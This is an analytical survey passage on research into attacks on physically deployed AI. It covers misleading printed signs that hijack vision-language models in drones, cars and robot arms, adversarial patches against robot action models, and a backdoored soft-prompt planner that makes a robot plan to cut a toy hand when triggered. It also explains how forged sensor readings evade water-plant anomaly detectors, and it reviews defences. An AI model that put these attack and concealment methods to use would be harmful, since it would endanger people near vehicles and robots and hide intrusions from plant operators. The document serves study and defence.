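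Let π stand for one combination of wording and colours, and g(Iᵢ, π) for image i with that sign added. The search looks for the π that maximises

Σ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ], summed over the known images,

where yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants and 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Using many images serves the same purpose as averaging over viewing angles did for the printed turtle.

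The search has two stages. In the first, another language model proposes short phrases, tries each one on the target and uses the results to propose better ones. The team kept at most ten phrases. In the second, an optimiser chooses a phrase and the colours of its letters and background. Each colour is three numbers from 0 to 255, so ten phrases allow 10 × 256⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, combinations. The optimiser tests a random sample, keeps the most successful signs and draws the next sample mostly from similar ones.

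A sign's colour can determine whether a model obeys it. In one DriveLM scene with pedestrians on a crossing, GPT-4o chose to stop despite a sign with an instruction to go ahead, but chose to go when the same word appeared in different colours. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that the researchers don't fully understand why appearance has this effect. The model may already have been close to changing its answer, so that slightly more legible or official-looking text was enough. These models can also give different answers to the same image, so a single pair of pictures is weak evidence.

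Burbano and colleagues' comparison across many images is more informative. Without a good phrase, the landing attack on GPT-4o worked in only 6.3% of cases, even with optimised colours. Phrases from the first stage, shown in plain colours such as black and white, worked in 25.5% of cases, and the full search raised the rate to 72.8%. Some of the gain from the full search may come from choosing the best phrase, because the plain-colour test used every phrase on the list. For CloudTrack, the full search raised the rate only from 86.5% to 92.0%.

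### What the success rates measure

The team tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a local computer, on just over 100 images in total. The driving images were real photographs from a public dataset, and the drone images came from simulators. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows cover images that were not used in the search.

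| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the images used in the search, the best rates were 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for DriveLM and 92.5% for CloudTrack. The paper's introduction gives up to 95.5% for CloudTrack, but its results table does not support that figure and its conclusion gives 93%. UC Santa Cruz's announcement gives 68.1% for landing, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.

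The attack works much better against GPT-4o than against InternVL. In the DriveLM test, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases with no sign, and the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, improving a model's text recognition could make it more vulnerable.

For the robotic car, the team printed the signs and photographed them with the car's own camera in different positions and lighting. The success rates are based on the model's answers to these photographs, so a rate of 87.8% doesn't mean that the car crashed in 87.8% of runs. The paper doesn't give the number of photographs. The car test is at level 2 because it used printed signs and a research vehicle. The other tests are at level 1.

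One simulation did include the drone's movement. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it chose that roof in 92% of runs. GPT-4o's explanation was that the other roof looked empty but had nothing to indicate it was safe. The team doesn't report the number of runs and replayed the same flight path each time, so this figure describes one favourable scene.

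A sign designed to work across many images was more useful to an attacker than one designed for a single image. Against GPT-4o in the landing task, single-image signs worked on 84.4% of the images they were made for but only 48.4% of new ones, while the multi-image sign worked on about 71% of new images. The multi-image sign also worked in digitally added rain, although its success rate against GPT-4o in CloudTrack fell from 91% to 80%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also succeeded in individual trials, so people nearby may not understand a sign that the model can read.

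### Notes on a robot's table

Attackers may not need an elaborate search. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 misleading notes in hand-picked categories, printed them and placed them on a table where a robot arm was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables. They photographed the scene from above and asked three models which object the arm should pick up and which basket it should use, without moving the arm.

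GPT-4o followed the notes in 27.0% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. A friendly note with no instruction never caused the errors the attacker wanted. The study's 5,670 trials consist of ten runs of each of 567 combinations of model, scene, command and note. The runs used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so the effective sample size is closer to 567.

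Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a safety system or the robot's controller worked best, with success rates of 57% to 80% on GPT-4o and Gemini. Notes that looked like ordinary labels for a basket or work area never worked, although a false label on a roof was very effective in the landing test. This may be because the sorting commands already specified where the fruit should go, whereas the model in the landing test had to choose a roof, and a false label could influence that choice.

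More detailed commands didn't always help. Notes that replaced the user's sorting rule worked in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o when the user had stated the full rule, but never when the user had only named a destination. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had not simply misread the scene.

This work is also at level 2 because it physically tests a component. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers ten models in digital and physical settings. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) studies the same threat to smart glasses and still describes research on such physical attacks as limited.

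### Resistance to older attacks

Vision-language models may be better than older detectors at resisting patterns without words. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six of them on traffic signs, steering directions and vehicle detection. They then tested the models against three published attacks that were not in the training data: shadows cast on signs, the dirty road patch of Sato and colleagues, and a camouflage pattern for cars.

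The accuracy of conventional networks fell by 33% to 74%. The paper reports an average fall of under 8% for the vision-language models, but its detailed results average between 8 and 9 percentage points. On traffic signs, the vision-language models lost about 9 to 16 points, while the two conventional classifiers lost 39 and 73.

A second study, by a group at the same university, seems to point the other way. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) attacked three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. They put patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a motorway billboard. They made each patch using about 6,000 queries to one model, then tried it on the other two.

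At the crossing, the patches produced the unsafe recommendation in 72% to 84% of cases on the model they were designed for and in 58% to 72% on the others. Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as

T = (success on the new model) / (success on the original model).

For example, a patch designed for Dolphins worked in 76.0% of cases on Dolphins and 58.3% on OmniDrive, so T = 58.3/76.0 ≈ 0.77. The reported rates are 73% to 91% at the crossing and similar on the motorway.

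The paper gives a transfer rate of 0.85 for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, but the correct rate is 1.01, because the patch worked in 71.7% of cases on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive. The paper apparently divided by 84.4%, the success rate of the patch designed for OmniDrive. It concludes that OmniDrive's different vision encoder partly protects it from patches designed for other models. With the corrected rate, however, patches transfer to OmniDrive better than to either of the other two models, at an average rate of 0.89.

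Both studies can still be right, because they measured different things. MohajerAnsari and colleagues used attacks developed earlier against conventional networks, without adapting them to the new models. Fernandez and colleagues designed patches for vision-language models and transferred them to other vision-language models, which often have similar vision encoders. The researchers attribute 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to those encoders. An attack made for an old detector may therefore transfer poorly to a vision-language model even if attacks transfer well between vision-language models. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also asked for short, fixed answers after specific training, which leaves less room for error than open-ended driving advice.

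Neither result shows how well these models resist patterns in general. Burbano and colleagues computed a wordless patch directly against another vision-language model, LLaVA, for the landing task. It worked in only 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in 40% when it covered 64%. The bus shelter patches covered less than 1% of the image at the decisive moment, yet they worked far more often. Fernandez and colleagues optimised their patches for the model's whole answer, while the landing patch targeted only its final choice, and this difference may matter. But Fernandez and colleagues ran only five simulated trials per condition, and their tables don't show how often the models gave unsafe advice without a patch. Both pattern studies are at level 1.

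A vision-language model that resists adversarial patterns may still obey printed signs. A conventional stop sign detector can't follow written instructions because it can't understand them. A car maker that replaces it with a vision-language model might protect its cars from attacks that use shadows and stickers but expose them to attacks that use written instructions.

### Which vehicles let such a model drive?

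None of these studies identifies a vehicle on sale or in commercial service that lets a vision-language model control its driving. DriveLM, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD are research systems. Burbano and colleagues say that some commercial drone controllers can run general-purpose models, but this shows only that an owner could install one. Fernandez and colleagues note that manufacturers usually don't disclose which models they use, so such a vehicle could exist without appearing in the research literature.

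Speed has been one obstacle to using these models in cars. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for perception in a car. A version of LLaVA took 851 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 12 metres. NVILA, a model from late 2024, took 80 milliseconds. Both times come from a powerful data-centre processor that would be hard to fit in a car. A slower model could still advise on the route or on an unusual obstacle while faster software handles the steering. The effect of a malicious sign would then depend on how strongly that advice influences the faster software.

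### Defences for vehicles that have to read

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore instructions in the scene. When Samarakoon and colleagues added such a warning, the success rate of their notes fell from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini and from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query reduced the rates to 2.9% and 4.1%. Covering all detected text with a plain colour before the model received the image stopped every attack in 5,400 trials.

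None of these measures harmed the sorting task, but that task required no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that fetches medicine has to read the labels. The covering method also depends on a text detector, and an attacker could look for lettering that the detector misses but the model can read. Samarakoon and colleagues didn't test notes designed to get past the defences.

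A car can treat a stop sign as data and still stop if a sign recogniser detects the sign and a rule written by the developer determines the response. This works for a fixed list of official signs, which a separate component can recognise while the vision-language model receives an image with the text covered. The attacks on sign recognition described earlier would still apply, but the car would no longer follow instructions printed on a poster.

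Unofficial and temporary signs are harder to verify. When Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) presented *CHAI* at a conference, they pointed out that a vehicle has to work out which signs are legitimate and that signs can move. A road worker may hold up a board that sends traffic into the opposite lane, an instruction that a car should normally refuse. Authentication could help in a closed setting, such as a household where a robot takes orders only from the residents, but nobody can register in advance everyone who may need to direct traffic on a public street. A printed digital signature would also have to specify a place and time, because otherwise an attacker could copy it along with the sign and reuse it elsewhere or later.

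Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle should judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task. They don't say how to do this reliably, and the same sign could fool a vision-language model asked to make that judgement. A stricter rule would let written text make a vehicle more cautious but never less. The software would plan once with the text covered and once with it visible, then choose the safer plan. A poster could still stop the car but couldn't send it through a group of pedestrians. But the car would also get stuck behind a road worker waving it into the opposite lane, and would need help from a remote operator.

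That rule doesn't help CloudTrack, because the lettering on a police car is legitimate evidence of what the car is, and covering it would remove the information the drone needs. The drone would need another source, such as the patrol car's own position report. For the robotic car, a distance sensor that blocks forward movement when something is in the way would be enough, whatever the sign says.

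## Robots whose actions come from a learned model

A vision-language-action model outputs a robot's movements directly, whereas a vision-language model outputs text that other software has to turn into movement. Engineers train a vision-language-action model on demonstrations of robot tasks so that one network can follow many instructions, such as "put the bottle into the pot".

### From an image to a movement

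At each step the model takes a camera image I, an instruction l and often the current position of the robot's joints. Leaving out the joints, it computes

a = f(I, l).

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the action *a* of an arm with a gripper as seven numbers. Three specify the gripper's movement along the three axes, three specify its rotation, and the last specifies whether it opens or closes. One action might move the gripper 2 cm forward and 1 cm down and keep it open. The arm moves, the camera records a new image, and the model computes the next action. Some models, such as OpenVLA, choose each number from a fixed set of values, much as a language model chooses its next word. Others, such as Pi0 and RDT, start from random noise and refine it into a series of movements.

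A language model can also control a robot by writing a plan, such as finding an apple, picking it up and putting it on a cutting board. A conventional controller then works out the arm's path for each step. A person or a program can read the plan before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model outputs only the next few sets of numbers, and the numbers for a dangerous movement may look just like those for a useful one.

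### A printed patch beside the arm

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a printed patch on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The patch was 18 cm square and faced the overhead camera. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times without the patch and 50 times with it. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. These drops of 60 and 50 percentage points are uncertain by about 15 points either way, so chance can't explain them.

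Earlier patch attacks on these models assumed that the attacker knew the robot's entire run in advance. Wang and colleagues used only the first 10 to 40 camera images, although some of their simulated tasks last up to 520 steps. They placed the patch where the model's attention weights, which link words in the instruction to parts of the image, were strongest. They then adjusted the pattern to maximise

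Σ d² + 12 × Σ cos θ.

Here d is the distance by which the patch shifts the model's focus for a noun such as "bottle", and θ is the angle between the arm's movement and a direction that would bend its path sharply. The first sum draws the model's attention away from the object, and the second makes the arm swerve. In one set of simulated tasks, the first movement after the patch appeared was usually 30° to 60° off course. The arm often started to correct its course, but the patch was still in view and disturbed the next movements too.

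In simulation, an average of 81% of attempts failed when the patch was based on 30 images. That figure includes attempts that would have failed without the patch, so the comparison on the real arm is better evidence.

Wang and colleagues call the attack grey-box, but it needs the model's attention maps and gradients, so in practice the attacker must have the weights or a close copy. Anyone can download OpenVLA's weights. Computing the patch takes less than a minute on a data-centre processor, but the attacker still has to print it and put it in place, so the attack best suits a robot that repeats the same task.

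### A patterned sphere

Yang and colleagues attacked Pi0 and RDT with a patterned sphere 3 cm in radius, using only the models' outputs. The pattern contains 49,152 colour values, and testing each one separately would take far too many runs. The researchers instead changed all the values at once by small random amounts, ran the task, reversed the changes and ran it again. The estimated effect of value i is

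[L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ),

where P is the pattern, c is the size of the change, each Δᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and L is a score that falls as the attack gets better. A single estimate is very noisy, but the errors tend to cancel over many repetitions. The search took about a week on one data-centre processor.

The table shows average success rates over 13 simulated tasks and five real ones. The simulated averages were calculated from the paper's results for each task, because the averages it reports for the two conditions differ from these by up to 2.4 points.

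| Test | No sphere | With sphere | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulated, tidy table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 |
| RDT, simulated, cluttered | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 |
| Pi0, simulated, tidy table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 |
| Pi0, simulated, cluttered | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 |
| RDT, real robot | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 |
| Pi0, real robot | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 |

The paper's main figure, a reduction of 31.2% to 39.9%, is therefore in percentage points and comes from simulation. The loss is larger as a share of the original successes. On the cluttered table, the sphere eliminated 94% of RDT's successes. The 81.4% and 82.2% that the paper describes as drops in success on the real robot are the shares of the simulated effect that carried over to it.

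These models are easily disturbed even without an attack. Clutter and changes in lighting alone reduced Pi0's success rate from 76.7% to 35.7%, about as much as the sphere did on a tidy table. Yang and colleagues compared the patterned sphere with no sphere, so some of the drop they attributed to it may come from the presence of an unfamiliar object rather than from its pattern. The same objection applies to the printed patch on the real OpenVLA arm.

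### One patch against five models

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a patch using FastWAM, a world action model. Such models both choose actions and predict how the scene will change. "Policy" is the usual term in robotics for whatever chooses a robot's actions. They then tried the same patch, without adapting it, on two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and on two vision-language-action models. They also tested a random pattern for comparison.

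In simulation, they placed the 25 cm square patch under an object the robot had to handle. Each success rate below comes from 400 attempts. The last column is for one of two versions of the patch. The two versions performed similarly.

| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
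| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Pi0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random pattern accounts for about a quarter of the total effect on Pi0 and about half of it on FastWAM. Most of the damage to the other three models came from the pattern's design. The designed patterns therefore probably also caused much of the damage in the experiments on real robots, but measuring how much would require the same comparison there.

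The patch's position mattered a great deal. At three fixed places on the table away from the objects, the designed pattern left success rates between 51% and 91%. FastWAM did worse with a random pattern under the object than with the designed pattern elsewhere.

The transfer is impressive, but all five models performed the same benchmark tasks in the same simulated scenes, which probably helped. Liu and colleagues state that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the paper gives no success rates for that test, so level 1 is the safer rating. The sphere and the patch on the OpenVLA arm are at level 2 because they physically affected robots running research models.

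### A failed task or a chosen harm

All these attacks made robots fail at their tasks. Liu and colleagues came closest to letting the attacker choose how the robot fails. In six tasks that require handling two objects, they moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. The robots then completed 7 of 300 attempts, and in 265 of the 293 failures they had handled the first object correctly. An attacker can thus choose which object the robot mishandles, but not what the robot does with it.

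A robot that mishandles a glass or swings its arm near a person can hurt someone. But the three studies measured completed tasks and deviations in the arm's path, not collisions or contact forces, so they don't show how often this would happen. None of these patches made a robot carry out a harmful act the attacker chose, such as picking up a knife and using it. That is probably much harder than making a task fail, because the attacker would have to control a long series of movements, each based on a new camera image, whereas one bad movement at the wrong moment can ruin a task. Liu and colleagues note that earlier attacks could push a model towards chosen actions, but steering individual movements falls short of completing a harmful task.

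### A hidden trigger in a planner

An attacker who targets a written plan needs to change only a few steps, and the controller then carries out the altered plan. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University showed this in *MuTRAP*, which plants a backdoor in a robot's language-model planner.

Many robots send their requests to a general language model on a server, which the robot's owner can't retrain. The owner can instead train a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that the software adds to each request to adapt the model's answers to the robot's work. In *MuTRAP* the attacker either supplies the training data or controls this training. The training minimises the sum of two errors:

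L(plan for a normal request, correct plan) + L(plan for a request with the trigger, harmful plan).

The first term keeps the robot working normally, and the second trains the planner to write the attacker's plan when a trigger word appears. The language model on the server remains unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

The attacker can plant several triggers and switch between them to avoid suspicion. With ten hand-picked triggers, however, the planner also produced the harmful plan in response to words that were not triggers, in up to 71.6% of cases. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore used a search to choose the triggers, which cut that rate to 2.5%.

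In tests with two triggers on seven language models, a trigger produced the full harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, the planners' accuracy was at least 99.4%, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose the backdoor. On six household tasks in a simulator, five planners did slightly better on average with the backdoor than without it. Even the clean versions completed only 37% to 69% of these tasks.

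The team also installed the planner on a mobile robot with an arm and asked it to serve an apple, adding a trigger word. The planner instructed the robot to put the apple on a cutting board, take a toy knife and cut a toy hand. Unlike the patch studies, this shows a harmful act chosen by the attacker, but it is a single demonstration without a success rate. The demonstration is at level 2, and the high rates from the planning tests are at level 1.

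The attacker has to reach the system twice, first during training and later to get the trigger word into a request. Anyone allowed to speak to the robot could easily supply the trigger word. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors in vision-language-action models as well. Other researchers have worded requests so that robots with language-model planners broke their safety rules.

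### A second model that reads the plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence from much the same group, uses a second, trusted language model to check the plan one step at a time. The software first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. The model then assesses the next step, and if it finds no danger, another query to the model updates the state of the room. Tracking the state is meant to catch harm that develops over several steps, each of which could look harmless without the earlier ones. For example, a robot might pour detergent into a glass, do some unrelated chores and then empty the glass into a coffee maker.

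To test the defence, Altaweel and colleagues started with 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour, sometimes scattered among harmless steps. They compared the full method with a simpler one, in which the judge reads the whole plan once. With the simpler method, three of the six judges caught 85.5% to 95.5% of the harmful plans, and the other three caught 51% to 79%. The full method substantially improved the results of those weaker three, especially on the harder plans.

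For the better judges the full method mostly added false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, precision (the share of flagged plans that really were harmful) fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, while the share of harmful plans it caught went from 95.5% to 94.6%. For every 100 harmful plans in the test, that means

94.6 × (1/0.689 − 1) ≈ 43

false alarms, compared with about 7 when the judge read the plan once. The judge objected, for example, when a robot threw away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. In a home almost every plan is harmless, so false alarms would vastly outnumber real ones, and the owner might switch the check off.

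The choice of method should therefore depend on the judge, as Altaweel and colleagues also recommend. Their results are at level 1. They ran one of the harmful plans on a real robot, which threw away a medicine container, but this demonstrated the danger and not the defence. They also inserted the harmful steps themselves instead of taking plans from the *MuTRAP* planner. A judge would probably catch a plan to cut someone's hand, since the danger is obvious from a single step.

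None of this carries over directly to a vision-language-action model, which has no written plan to judge. A checker would have to use the camera image and a few numbers to predict where the arm will go and what it will touch, fast enough to stop the arm.

### The model, the machine or the combination

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two established, competing views of where such failures come from. In one, the robot is essentially a vulnerable language model with a body, so researchers study jailbreaks, planted instructions and backdoors. In the other, the robot is a physical system with unreliable sensors, motors and timing, so researchers study spoofed signals and unstable control. The paper argues that both views miss many failures, because parts that each work correctly can be dangerous together.

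The robot's software can be divided into three layers. The first chooses the goal g that best fits the instruction, the second chooses the path τ with the lowest cost for that goal, and the third chooses the motor commands u that follow the path most closely. The layers' objectives rarely include physical danger. Information also gets lost between layers. If the first layer passes on only "move the cup to the shelf", and not that the cup is full of hot coffee, the second may choose a fast path past someone's face, which the third then follows accurately.

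Ma and colleagues add that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, so no list of safe actions is enough. They also argue that safe steps can combine into an unsafe sequence. The detergent in the coffee maker is a good example, but supporters of the first view can reply that the better judges in the *PROTEA* tests caught most such plans by reading them alone. This suggests that a better language model would prevent many of these failures. Supporters of the second view can reply that a limit on force protects people whatever the cause of a bad movement.

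The survey supports its argument with other people's experiments, many of them on ordinary errors, so it can't settle how attacks succeed. The attacks described here usually exploited a specific weakness. The patches exploit the learned model, and *MuTRAP* exploits its training. Replacing the poisoned soft prompt would remove that backdoor without changing the rest of the robot. The combination of the model with the rest of the robot matters more for what happens after the attacker gets in. A patch disturbs one movement, and the feedback loop carries the error into the following ones. The poisoned planner outputs an instruction to cut a hand, and the controller carries it out because it has no rule against that. So the argument of Ma and colleagues is more convincing about why an attack ends in physical harm than about how the attacker gets in.

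### Limits outside the model

Simple image filters barely help against patches. In simulation, JPEG compression reduced the average failure rate under Wang and colleagues' attack from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring reduced it to 80.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest retraining on adversarial examples and detecting attacks as they happen, but leave both for future work.

Controlling what the cameras can record may be more effective. When only one of three cameras could see the sphere, success fell by 14 to 19 points instead of 31 to 40. The results on patch placement also suggest keeping unfamiliar patterns away from the objects a robot handles. A factory can enforce that in a fenced work area, but it would be impractical in a home, where everyday items such as tablecloths may be patterned.

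Limits on speed and force don't require the robot to recognise an attack. The action of a vision-language-action model is a physical quantity, so ordinary code can check it before the arm moves. If the model asks for a movement of 10 cm in a tenth of a second, which is 1 metre per second, the code can cut it to 2.5 cm. The energy of a moving arm is

E = ½mv²,

so a quarter of the speed leaves a sixteenth of the energy. A force sensor can stop the arm on contact, and further rules can keep it out of areas where people stand. These checks need to run on a controller that the model can't change.

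With such limits, a robot attacked with a patch would still miss the bottle, but it would move more slowly and be less likely to injure someone. This expectation rests on physics, because none of the experiments above tested it. OpenPilot's steering limit is a warning, since it slowed the effect of the dirty road patch but couldn't keep the car in its lane. An arm can usually stop and wait, though, which is less safe for a car on a motorway or a drone in the air.

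A limit on movement also can't correct a bad goal. Ma and colleagues point out that a controller can respect every physical constraint while carrying out an unsafe instruction. For example, an arm can pour detergent into a coffee maker slowly and gently. They also cite criticism that industrial robot standards such as ISO 10218 were written for structured work areas and only partly cover changing situations where people and robots work together.

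A robot with a written plan can have both a judge to check its goal and limits on its movement. With a vision-language-action model, the owner has to restrict the goals another way, for example by keeping knives, medicine and cleaning products out of the arm's reach.

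## Learned monitoring and forecasting in industrial plants and power grids

In a waterworks, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read tank levels, flows and pressures, switch pumps and valves, and report the readings to a central supervisory system. A learned anomaly detector can check these readings and raise an alarm when they become inconsistent with each other. Unlike a robot policy, the detector doesn't control any equipment, so fooling it is useful only to an attacker who needs to hide other interference with the plant.

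Plants have few recordings of attacks, because making them could damage equipment. Engineers therefore often train the detector on normal operation alone. A common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that takes in the readings and learns to output the same ones. It reproduces normal combinations accurately and unusual ones badly. With n readings rᵢ and reconstructed values vᵢ, the error is

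E = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − vᵢ)²,

and the detector raises an alarm if E exceeds a threshold θ.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) attacks a detector of this kind. The detector's threshold is higher than the error of 99.5% of the time steps in the training data. With one set of readings a second, the other 0.5% would cause 432 false alarms a day, so the detector averages the error over several time steps before determining whether to raise an alarm.

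### Three sensors and one false reading

Suppose a pump has sensors for its speed, the flow and the pressure in the pipe behind it. The readings run from 0 to 1 and normally rise and fall together, so a very simple autoencoder could reconstruct each one as the average of all three. The threshold is 0.01. An intruder partly closes a valve, and the readings become 0.6 for speed, 0.5 for flow and 0.9 for pressure. Their average is 0.667, which gives

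E = (0.067² + 0.167² + 0.233²)/3 ≈ 0.029,

and the alarm sounds.

If the intruder controls the pressure reading and reports 0.55, the average also becomes 0.55 and the error falls to

E = (0.05² + 0.05² + 0²)/3 ≈ 0.0017.

The alarm stays silent while the real pressure is still 0.9. Any reported pressure from 0.36 to 0.74 would work, so the intruder doesn't need to know the model exactly.

An intruder who controls only the flow reading fails. The best false value is 0.75, halfway between the other two readings, and it still leaves an error of 0.015. Replaying an old pressure reading can also fail. If the intruder replays a reading of 0.2, recorded one night when the pump was running slowly, the error is again 0.029, because the pressure now looks too low by the same amount that it looked too high before.

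### Hiding attacks on two water systems

Erba and colleagues used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated town water network and has 43 readings every 15 minutes. It covers a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a real test plant in Singapore and has 82 readings every second. It covers 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks over two days.

They compared three ways of hiding an attack. In a replay, the intruder sends readings recorded at the same time of day some days earlier. The white-box attack starts with the reading that has the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from its normal range, and keeps those that lower the error. It repeats this until the total error is below the detector's threshold or the attempts run out. In the black-box attack, the intruder records normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, passes the abnormal readings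 through this network and sends the output instead. This intruder can't test readings on the plant's detector, because a failed attempt might raise the alarm.

The table shows recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged.

| Readings the intruder can change | Dataset | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
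| All | WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Those of one PLC | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Those of one PLC | WADI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Recall counts time steps, not attacks. A single alarm during a long attack may be enough to alert an operator, so a recall of 0.14 doesn't mean that 86% of the attacks went undetected. The paper would be more useful to a plant operator if it also reported how many attacks raised no alarm.

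An intruder who can change every reading doesn't need machine learning, since replaying earlier readings works at least as well as the other methods. But real water networks are spread out. A pumping station may be kilometres from the reservoir and have its own PLC, so someone who breaks into one station may not be able to change the readings from another. Replayed readings from one station can then contradict genuine readings from the rest, as in the pump example. The white-box and black-box attacks take the relationships between readings into account.

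In replay attacks, which readings the intruder controls seems to matter at least as much as how many. Erba and colleagues generalize too far when they conclude that replay makes detection easier unless it covers at least 95% of the readings. Their conclusion describes one set of BATADAL tests, in which replay helped the intruder only when it covered 40 of the 43 readings. When the intruder replayed the readings of a single PLC in the same network, recall fell almost as far as under the more elaborate attacks. On WADI, replaying as few as three well-chosen readings lowered recall.

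The black-box attack needs little recorded data. With 16 hours of WADI recordings, it cut recall to 0.24. The full recordings gave a weaker result, 0.31, so differences of this size may be mostly chance. When the intruder could read and change data only within one PLC, recall was higher, at 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. The attack also worked on BATADAL against detectors with two other network designs.

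The researchers then ran the detector live at the WADI plant and manipulated the equipment in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either the white-box or the black-box attack concealed them. The black-box attack computed each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, which was fast enough because new readings arrived every 10 seconds. The live test is level 2 evidence, with the reservation that the researchers manipulated real equipment but simulated the change to the reported readings instead of intercepting them on the network. The dataset results are level 1 evidence.

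### Flat lines and other kinds of detector

Many detectors don't use neural networks. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four such detectors against much cruder forgeries. The forgeries replaced sensor readings with a constant average, random noise with the right average and spread, or old recordings. Three of the four were vulnerable.

One of them, PASAD, learns how a single sensor normally behaves over time and measures how far new readings are from the centre of that pattern. When a tank sensor reported only its long-term average, PASAD's recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06, because a flat line at the average lies close to the centre. Another detector learns rules about which readings and events go together. Constant readings cut its recall from 0.47 to 0.0005 because the plant appeared to have stopped, so the rules about events never applied. Noise escaped detection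 only after the researchers changed how they forged the pump and valve states, because the earlier forged states had been breaking other rules.

Erba and Tippenhauer point out that a person could spot these forgeries. The exact figures are less certain than the existence of the weakness, because they had to rebuild two of the detectors and read PASAD's threshold off a published graph. They also couldn't reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on two datasets.

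The fourth detector resisted, which the paper attributes to the properties that detector checked. Readings can be consistent across sensors, over time and in their statistical distribution, and a forgery that preserves one kind of consistency may break another. A constant value, for example, never jumps, but its distribution is obviously wrong. However, *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022) extended the comparison to six detectors and found them generally vulnerable. Attacks designed for neural networks also transferred surprisingly well to other kinds of detector. *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a later paper by Erba and Tippenhauer, presents an attack that completely evaded a wide range of detectors and had to change fewer samples than earlier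 black-box attacks.

*Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) proposes combining several detectors as a countermeasure. This should help against crude forgeries, since each detector can check something the others miss. An intruder who knows all the detectors could still search for readings that pass every one, though that search should be harder.

PASAD does better in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), which simulates an intruder who learns a model of a fluoride dosing process and then forges readings to match. PASAD detected these attacks more reliably than CUSUM, a conventional test that adds up small deviations until they become significant. This level 1 result is compatible with the earlier one, because PASAD can outperform CUSUM against a gradual attack and still fail to flag a flat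 line.

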